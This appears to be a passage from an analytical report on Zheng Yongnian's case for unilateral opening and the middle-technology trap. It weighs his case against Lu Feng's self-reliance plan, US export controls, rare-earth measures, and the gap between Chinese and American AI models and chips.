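Across the list, China changes what it asks for in return for access to its market. Under its "market for technology" policy, adopted in the 1980s, foreign carmakers got customers and their Chinese partners were supposed to learn from them. Zheng and Li think the policy failed in the long run. Brilliance, BMW's partner since 2003, went bankrupt in November 2020 with no core technology of its own. Zheng and Li propose "market for rules" instead, and admire the European Union, which has no internet giants but uses its market to shape how the internet is regulated.

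This is hard to reconcile with unilateral opening. If China lets everyone in without conditions, it can no longer trade market access for influence. Zheng and Li could reply that a busy, open market spreads its rules without any bargain, but the European Union gets companies to follow its rules by threatening to shut them out.

### Self-reliance and Lu Feng's plan

In the talk, Zheng argues mainly against people who say that China will make tomorrow whatever the Americans block today. On this view, China gains whether the West opens or closes, so "China wins twice". Zheng and Li answer that invention takes a lot of money and time and may still fail.

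The wish for self-reliance extends beyond hotheads online. According to *Navigating complexity*, a study of how China and the West talk about globalisation, more and more elite Chinese thinkers regard decoupling as inevitable. It quotes Xi as saying that China can be secure only by holding key technologies "in our own hands".

The Peking University professor Lu Feng makes a much better case than the one Zheng attacks. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Lu argues that China has companies at almost every stage of chipmaking, but they have dealt with foreigners rather than each other. Huawei's chip designers ordered from TSMC. The Chinese company AMEC built the country's first chip-etching machines but had to sell them in Taiwan because mainland factories wouldn't buy them. Lu traces the problem to the early 1980s, when imports overwhelmed the domestic industry and China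 almost gave up its own chip research. In his account, the opening that Zheng praises helped create the dependence that Washington now exploits.

Lu wants a production line that makes 28-nanometre chips without risk of foreign interference. Factories would first replace American equipment with Chinese, Japanese, Korean and European machines, and later replace the foreign machines too. They would then move on to 14 nanometres. He defends starting with an old generation by pointing out that chips of 28 nanometres and above made up nearly 61% of world capacity in 2021, while those below 10 nanometres made up only 2%. A body answering directly to the Party leadership would coordinate the work, as one did for the bomb. But Lu calls chips the harder task, since companies have to grow and make products that customers will buy.

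Lu also wants China to retaliate by blocking sales of ASML's ordinary machines if the company withholds its best ones. He probably overestimates the leverage this would give China. He says Nvidia earned more than 70% of its revenue in China, but the company's own accounts show roughly a quarter.

Lu and Zheng agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Lu thinks decoupling is bad for everyone and rejects innovation behind closed doors, while Zheng and Li accept that independent invention matters. The failure of Brilliance is consistent with both Lu's account of history and Zheng and Li's. They disagree about how China can earn cooperation. Zheng would build trust by opening first, whereas Lu believes that the more China backs down, the more blows it will receive. *China should respond to U.S. Technological Decoupling through staggered opening* (Huang and Liang, 2022) takes a position in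 between, recommending that China open in stages and rebuild links in selected areas.

### Goods that the seller's government forbids

The hardest objection for Zheng to answer is that opening up would not let China buy technology that the seller's government bans from export. Even if China abolished every tariff, ASML still could not ship it an EUV machine. None of the five recommendations would change that directly.

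Zheng and Li would first look to suppliers outside the United States. They would treat the American embargo as a list of tasks and decide, item by item, where capital, technology and people from other developed countries could help. This approach was more promising in 2021 than after the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. The first stage of Lu's plan has the same weakness because it needs Japanese and European machines.

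Washington has tried to control talent as well as machines, though talent is harder to control. Its October 2022 rules restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *The Reshaping of US Science and Technology Talent Policy*, describe tighter visas and limits on joint research, which have made scientific exchange between the two countries scarcer and more expensive. Zhao and Chen still advise China to stay open while training more people at home.

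China and the United States also trade through third countries. In the September 2026 interview that Zhou translated, Zheng put direct trade with the United States at over $550 billion in the previous year and said that indirect trade made the total larger. Gui Yongtao of Peking University said in Phoenix's *Why Rare Earths Became a Key Bargaining Chip* (2026) that the two economies remain connected through other countries even where direct supply links have broken. This is plainly true for ordinary goods, but the American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres aims to close this route for advanced chips. Zheng also has doubts about the new regional trade blocs, which he described in *If China and the US Are Stable, the World Is Stable* (2026) as "small opening, big closure", open to their members and shut to others.

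Last, he counts on a divided West. In August 2026 he predicted that exclusive "chip alliances" would struggle to succeed, according to a speech summary in Huxiu's *Zheng Yongnian: How Can China and the US Escape Economic Imbalance?* (2026). Three months later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising closer coordination on sensitive technology and supply chains. *The San Francisco Declaration Cannot Stop Open AI Cooperation* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, plays down the agreement, citing a Spanish institute that had called the group's earlier declaration a non-binding political signal. But even a loose alliance can succeed if it includes the few countries that make the machines China needs.

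Zheng's replies work well for knowledge, people and everyday trade, but at a true chokepoint they depend on the hope that some supplier will eventually break with the others and sell to China.

### Beijing's conduct in 2025 and 2026

Some of Beijing's policies resemble Zheng's advice. China Policy's summary *doubling down on unilateral opening to shape global trade rules* lists lower tariffs, fewer sectors closed to foreign investors and new duty-free zones. A speaker at the launch of Zheng's book on unilateral opening praised China for cutting its average tariff from 15.3% to 7.4%. The summary does not credit Zheng with any of these policies, and officials supported opening long before his book came out.

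The K visa, launched in autumn 2025, comes closest to Zheng's argument about talent. It lets young foreign graduates in science and engineering live and work in China without an employer to sponsor them, according to EqualOcean, a Chinese business news site. Monroe (2026), in *Talent Should Not Be Decoupled*, contrasts such visas with the growing restrictions in the United States. China introduced the visa without waiting for the United States to reciprocate, which makes it unilateral opening in Zheng's sense. It met a nationalist reaction, with many Chinese complaining online that foreigners would compete with unemployed graduates. It is too early to tell whether leading scientists will come and stay.

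China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, work in the opposite direction. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and in October it announced rules that also covered some foreign products containing Chinese material. That November, Trump withdrew a threat of new tariffs and Beijing suspended controls for a year, according to a Financial Times comment in Guancha.cn's *Trump Should Be Ashamed of This Concession to China* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments discussed extending the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

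Zheng defended the controls that month in a Greater Bay Area Review interview that CTB with Zhou Zhou published in English. He said China uses rare earths only to respond to American pressure, and called this "stopping war through strength". Gui also thinks the controls are most useful as a deterrent. But answering restrictions with restrictions is reciprocity, and Zheng and Li had written that China's strength lay in its market and potential for opening rather than in "sparring" with the United States. The episode fits Lu's theory better, because a threat to American supplies won a concession.

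Zheng had also softened towards the advocates of self-reliance, whom he had sided against in 2022. In the same interview he noted that some Chinese companies wanted to buy Nvidia's H200 chips and others wanted none, and said that every country has to balance such interests.

The AI dialogue with Washington looks more like the trust-building he recommended. Officials held a first round during trade talks in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit the two governments agreed to keep discussing the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. Both sides agreed to it, so the opening was reciprocal rather than unilateral. It did not loosen the chip controls, which Washington tightened again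 five days after Bessent's announcement.

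## The case from industry: China's dependence, chips and AI

Zheng advises China to stay open partly because he thinks its industry cannot yet make everything the country needs. If it could, closing would do China much less harm. He assessed Chinese industry in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in November 2023, in the same article that compares China with earlier rivals of the United States. He placed China in the middle because it could absorb and improve foreign technology but trailed the leaders in many fields and lacked original inventions.

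### The middle-technology trap

A poor country can grow for decades on borrowed technology by taking over industries that richer countries are moving abroad and using its low wages to run them profitably. Zheng argues that this can carry a country to middle income but seldom beyond, because multinational companies keep their core technology at home. Growth stalls if local companies neither bring the borrowed technology up to the best standard nor invent their own. He calls this the middle-technology trap and offers it as a cause of the stalled growth already known as the "middle-income trap".

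He lists five ways a country can fall into the trap, three of them domestic. Local companies may fail to improve on the mature technology that foreigners transfer to them. The country may give its researchers too little freedom of thought or cut them off from the outside world. Its scientists and engineers may leave for better jobs and pay. The other two causes are external. Leading countries may hold back a competitor that is catching up, and geopolitical rivals may impose technology blockades or decouple. Zheng sees both motives in the chip controls. By his account, China would still face the trap if Washington lifted every restriction.

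The link between technology and income is looser than Zheng suggests. Australia became rich largely by exporting minerals and farm goods. He says the rule applies especially to large economies, which is reasonable, since mineral exports couldn't support 1.4 billion people. But in 2024 China's income per person was already within a few per cent of the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. China could pass that threshold while still importing its best chips.

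### A scale without a method

Zheng rates applied technology on a scale of 1 to 10 and puts China at "4 to 7", below the 8 to 10 that would mean world-leading quality. His second complaint concerns original invention, which he calls going "from 0 to 1". This is a separate matter, because a country could in principle reach 10 by perfecting other people's inventions without making any of its own. His third complaint is that the fields where China does lead are scattered and don't form a system. The English text is a machine translation, but the Chinese version that IPP reprinted gives the same figures.

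He does not explain how he arrived at them. The article defines none of the ten steps, scores no industries and names no indicators, so the scale is a figure of speech. Yet at a forum in May 2024, according to the transcript in IPP's quarterly, he said that a country's technology is either backward or advanced and that objective standards exist for telling which.

A companion study in the same issue, Lai and Meng's *Analysis of China's Medium Technology Status* (2023), did use data but did not use the ten-point scale. Lai and Meng conceded that scholars have no agreed way to measure medium technology. They found that China spent $465 billion on research in 2018, second only to America's $618 billion. In 2019 China accounted for about 10% of "triadic" patent families, which cover inventions protected in the United States, Europe and Japan, compared with 23% for the United States and 31% for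 Japan. In medium- and high-tech manufacturing, China rose from 23rd of 63 economies in 2000 to fourth in 2021 on a measure of export strength that counts only value added domestically.

By these figures, China is in the upper middle and rising fast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is in a trap. Lai and Meng reply that the trap is about distance from the leaders, and that a country can improve every year without closing the gap. But in their own data, China is closing the gap on several measures. The data also conflict with Zheng's ranking of manufacturing powers, which puts the United States first, Europe and Japan second, and China third. On an index of the variety and complexity of exports, Japan came first in 2020, the United States 12th and China 17th.

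National averages are also a poor guide to chokepoints. China ranked sixth for electronics and optical goods on the export measure, yet Lai and Meng cite a Chinese government institute's estimate that it depended on imports for 80% of its integrated circuits. A country can be good at nearly everything in a supply chain and still be held back because it lacks one machine. Not everyone in China accepted the diagnosis. In *Can China pull itself out of the ‘middle technology trap’*, Chik, Peng and Zhang (2024) reported a debate over whether China had a significant gap to close at all.

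### Three conditions for escape

According to the Chinese version, a country needs three things to get out of the trap: many universities and institutes capable of basic research, many companies or other bodies that can turn research into applied technology, and an open financial system to pay for both. If one is missing, innovation stalls at some point. Zheng and He (2024) later called these conditions a "troika" in *Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area among world’s bay areas* and used them to plan a research centre for the region.

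Zheng complains that official guidelines count applied research as basic research, and that the evaluation system pushes scientists towards work that looks useful. He wants researchers to have decent pay, shared laboratories and freedom from administrators. He also thinks universities can keep exchanging ideas when relations are bad, because foreign governments worry mainly about applied technology. If direct contact with Americans becomes difficult, he suggests, Chinese scientists could meet them in Southeast Asia.

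He criticizes companies more harshly. Chinese firms, he writes, try to make every component themselves and hardly buy from one another, so their suppliers face little competition. American companies keep the most valuable work and leave the rest to specialists. Zheng credits antitrust law for this rather than better character, citing the Microsoft case, and proposes that China legally require large private companies to open their supply chains to smaller ones. His description of Chinese firms is too sweeping for a country whose phone and electric-car makers rely on dense networks of suppliers, but it fits the chip industry that Lu Feng described, in which Chinese factories would not buy Chinese tools.

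Zheng considers the lack of venture capital China's biggest financial weakness. State banks prefer large state companies. State investment funds could take more risks, but a venture investment typically needs 8 to 15 years to pay off, and the funds' managers stay in post for three to five years. A manager has little reason to make an investment that will reward a successor. He suggests giving these managers independent status, as Singapore does, and using Hong Kong to raise money abroad.

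The government's preferred remedy is the "new whole-nation system", which mobilises the state, companies and research institutes behind chosen technological goals. Zheng supports it, arguing that every powerful modern country has had something similar, and points to the huge American research programmes after the Second World War. But he insists that China run it with the door "wide open", for the same reasons he opposes isolation in general.

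This is hard to reconcile with his other reforms. He wants administrators to leave scientists alone and companies to follow the market, but a national campaign gives officials more to decide. He makes an exception for military and strategic technology, which he says state companies or private ones chosen by the state may develop. Advanced chips are both civilian and strategic, so it is unclear under his rule who should be in charge.

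The effort to build a Chinese EUV machine shows how hard openness is in practice. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Foreign experience was evidently valuable, as Zheng would expect, but nobody could run such a project openly without alerting the governments trying to stop it.

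### Where the weaknesses in chips belong

Zheng does not go through the chip industry condition by condition, but his definitions make it possible to do so.

| Weakness in chips | Condition it falls under | Effect of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Few original ideas for future chips and materials | Basic research | Somewhat worse, through limits on scientific contact |
| No commercial EUV machines | Conversion into applied technology | Much worse |
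| Dependence on American design software | Conversion | Worse when Washington withholds it |
| Too little high-bandwidth memory | Conversion | Worse since December 2024 |
| Chinese factories' reluctance to buy Chinese tools | Conversion | Better, because they have fewer alternatives |
| Shortage of patient private capital | Finance | Little direct effect |

Most of the weaknesses are in conversion. Scientists have understood the basic physics of EUV light for decades, but ASML and its partners spent some twenty years turning it into a machine that a factory could run day and night. Chipmakers also learn by adjusting hundreds of steps until most of the chips on a wafer work, and a company that can't buy the latest machines can't get that practice. More freedom for physicists would help China with the technology of the 2040s but do little for its factories now.

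China has plenty of public money for its chip industry. Beijing's national chip fund, founded in 2014, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. Some earlier public money was wasted. Hongxin, a chipmaker in Wuhan, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan but collapsed before starting production. That supports Zheng's point that finance is useless without companies able to turn research into products. Private capital is scarcer, and since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips and AI. These investment rules are separate from export controls, but they aggravate the weakness that worries Zheng most.

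### Remarks on AI in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek surprised the industry with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost much less to train. Zheng responded that February in a post on a university social media account, summarised in The Korea Times article *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*. He called R1 and its predecessor a breakthrough but said they left the overall American lead intact. China still could not produce advanced semiconductors and lagged in data quality. He warned that "excessive nationalism" would harm China as the competition grew fiercer.

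He was unusually frank about the data problem. The United States had data from all over the world, he wrote, while China's were "isolated" by the limited openness of its internet, and Chinese companies, ministries and regions did not pool their data. He also wanted a national policy of open-source AI. Many Chinese companies had built products on Western open-source software and then made those products closed-source, which he thought would leave the companies behind in the long run. In both cases he was applying his general argument for openness to barriers that China itself had put up.

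By September he had turned to regulation. In the interview that Sinification reprinted, he said that "artificial intelligence is becoming the base" of domestic and international orders, as the technologies of earlier industrial revolutions had been. He placed China between a permissive United States and an over-regulated European Union. He cited Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore, as evidence that Chinese rules were driving companies away.

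Manus is a weak example because it had good reasons to leave China whatever regulators did. Its agent relied on Claude, which the American developer Anthropic does not offer in China, and its main new investor was an American venture firm subject to the restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. China does require security reviews of AI services before public release, which must delay some products, but DeepSeek and its rivals developed under the same rules.

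Zheng's view of Chinese invention had also changed. In 2023 he had described China as fairly good at applying technology and bad at inventing it. In a front-page article in China's Economic Daily on 6 November 2025, which IPP reprinted, he wrote that a large amount of original technology was emerging in China, especially in biomedicine, the internet and AI, but that poor regulation kept some of it from being used. He did not say that he had revised his earlier diagnosis, and he still considered the financial system inadequate.

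The latest remarks attributed to Zheng are in AI News' *US-China Tech Rivalry*, a machine-written summary from April 2026. It attributes to him the view that the rivalry depends on which country can attract talented people to its clusters of cities. It also reports a warning that price wars among Chinese companies waste resources and help competitors such as Tesla. The summary is poor evidence for his wording, but the view on talent is consistent with the September interview, which IPP published in Chinese. In it, he welcomed the K visa but said that foreign scientists also need somewhere for their families to live well.

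DeepSeek is a partial counterexample to his emphasis on foreign talent. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had trained and worked only in China. This suggests that brain drain matters less in AI than it used to, although those researchers still learned from papers and software published abroad.

### Models are months behind, chips are years behind

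In late 2026 the best AI models that anyone can download are Chinese, but they trail the leading American models by some months. Zheng was therefore right that DeepSeek had not ended the American lead, but his score of "4 to 7" for Chinese AI models is too low on any reading of his scale.

The gap in chips is much wider. The American rules measure chips by total processing performance, which allows a rough comparison. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, scores about 15,800, and its successor, the B200, about 36,000. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, scores roughly 12,000. Under the plan that Huawei published in September 2025, its first chip for 2026 would score only about 8,000, and the company would reach the level of the H200 in late 2027, more than three years after the H200 went on sale.

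Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and can do more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but it needs about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity but fewer chips to spare, and CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's rack.

Huawei's output of AI chips is harder to establish. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. He had an interest in showing that the export controls worked, and some outside analysts put output several times higher. Part of the difference came from foreign parts. Inspections of Huawei's Ascend chips found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had obtained before tighter rules cut off the supply. Its 2025 output therefore overstates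 what Chinese factories could produce alone.

Foreign chips also help explain how the models stay so close. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of the slower Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Analysts believe there are 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which would be roughly a million chips if each needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips abroad, a practice the November 2026 rule is meant to stop.

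AI developers can also learn from published methods and from the answers of stronger models, while makers of lithography machines have no comparable shortcut. Learning from a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that China needs to lead in invention. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* quotes Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who argues that in the rivalry with the United States "innovative resilience may matter more" than breakthroughs. At an IPP seminar in December 2025, Zhuang Wenyue, a researcher at the institute, said that China could not afford to bet on giant computing centres as America has, and should put AI to work across its many industries. That is sensible advice for a country short of chips, but if the most valuable uses turn out to need the most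 capable models, China would still need a great many chips to run them for millions of customers.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed up substitution?

In the Chinese version of his 2023 article, Zheng asks whether American measures will keep China at its present middle level. His 2018 claim that bans backfire implies they won't.

The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. His remark counts against Zheng's emphasis on finance, at least for a company backed by a rich hedge fund. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, as the authorities wanted, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. The controls also hamper chipmaking, since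 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to make its most advanced chips without EUV lithography.

There is also good evidence of substitution. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which many in Washington had not expected so soon. The revenues of Naura and AMEC, two leading Chinese makers of chip factory equipment, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. DeepSeek's engineers also learned to get more out of limited computing power. Their V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion for each piece of text. It also does much of its arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers.

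None of this isolates the effect of the controls. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. Chinese factories were expanding fast and also bought record amounts of foreign equipment, so Naura and AMEC grew partly because the market did, not only by taking sales from rivals. Efficient models save money even for developers with plenty of chips, and American laboratories use similar methods. From the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators also contributed to the shortage of Nvidia chips by discouraging companies from buying them. Because so many restricted chips got through, the record shows the effect of leaky controls rather than strict ones.

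Both effects can also occur, but at different speeds. An AI developer feels a shortage of chips within months, while a toolmaker may need ten years to replace a foreign supplier. Controls could therefore hold back Chinese AI in the 2020s and still leave China with a stronger equipment industry in the 2030s. Whether that industry could survive open competition is unknown, because its customers have not been free to choose their suppliers since 2022.
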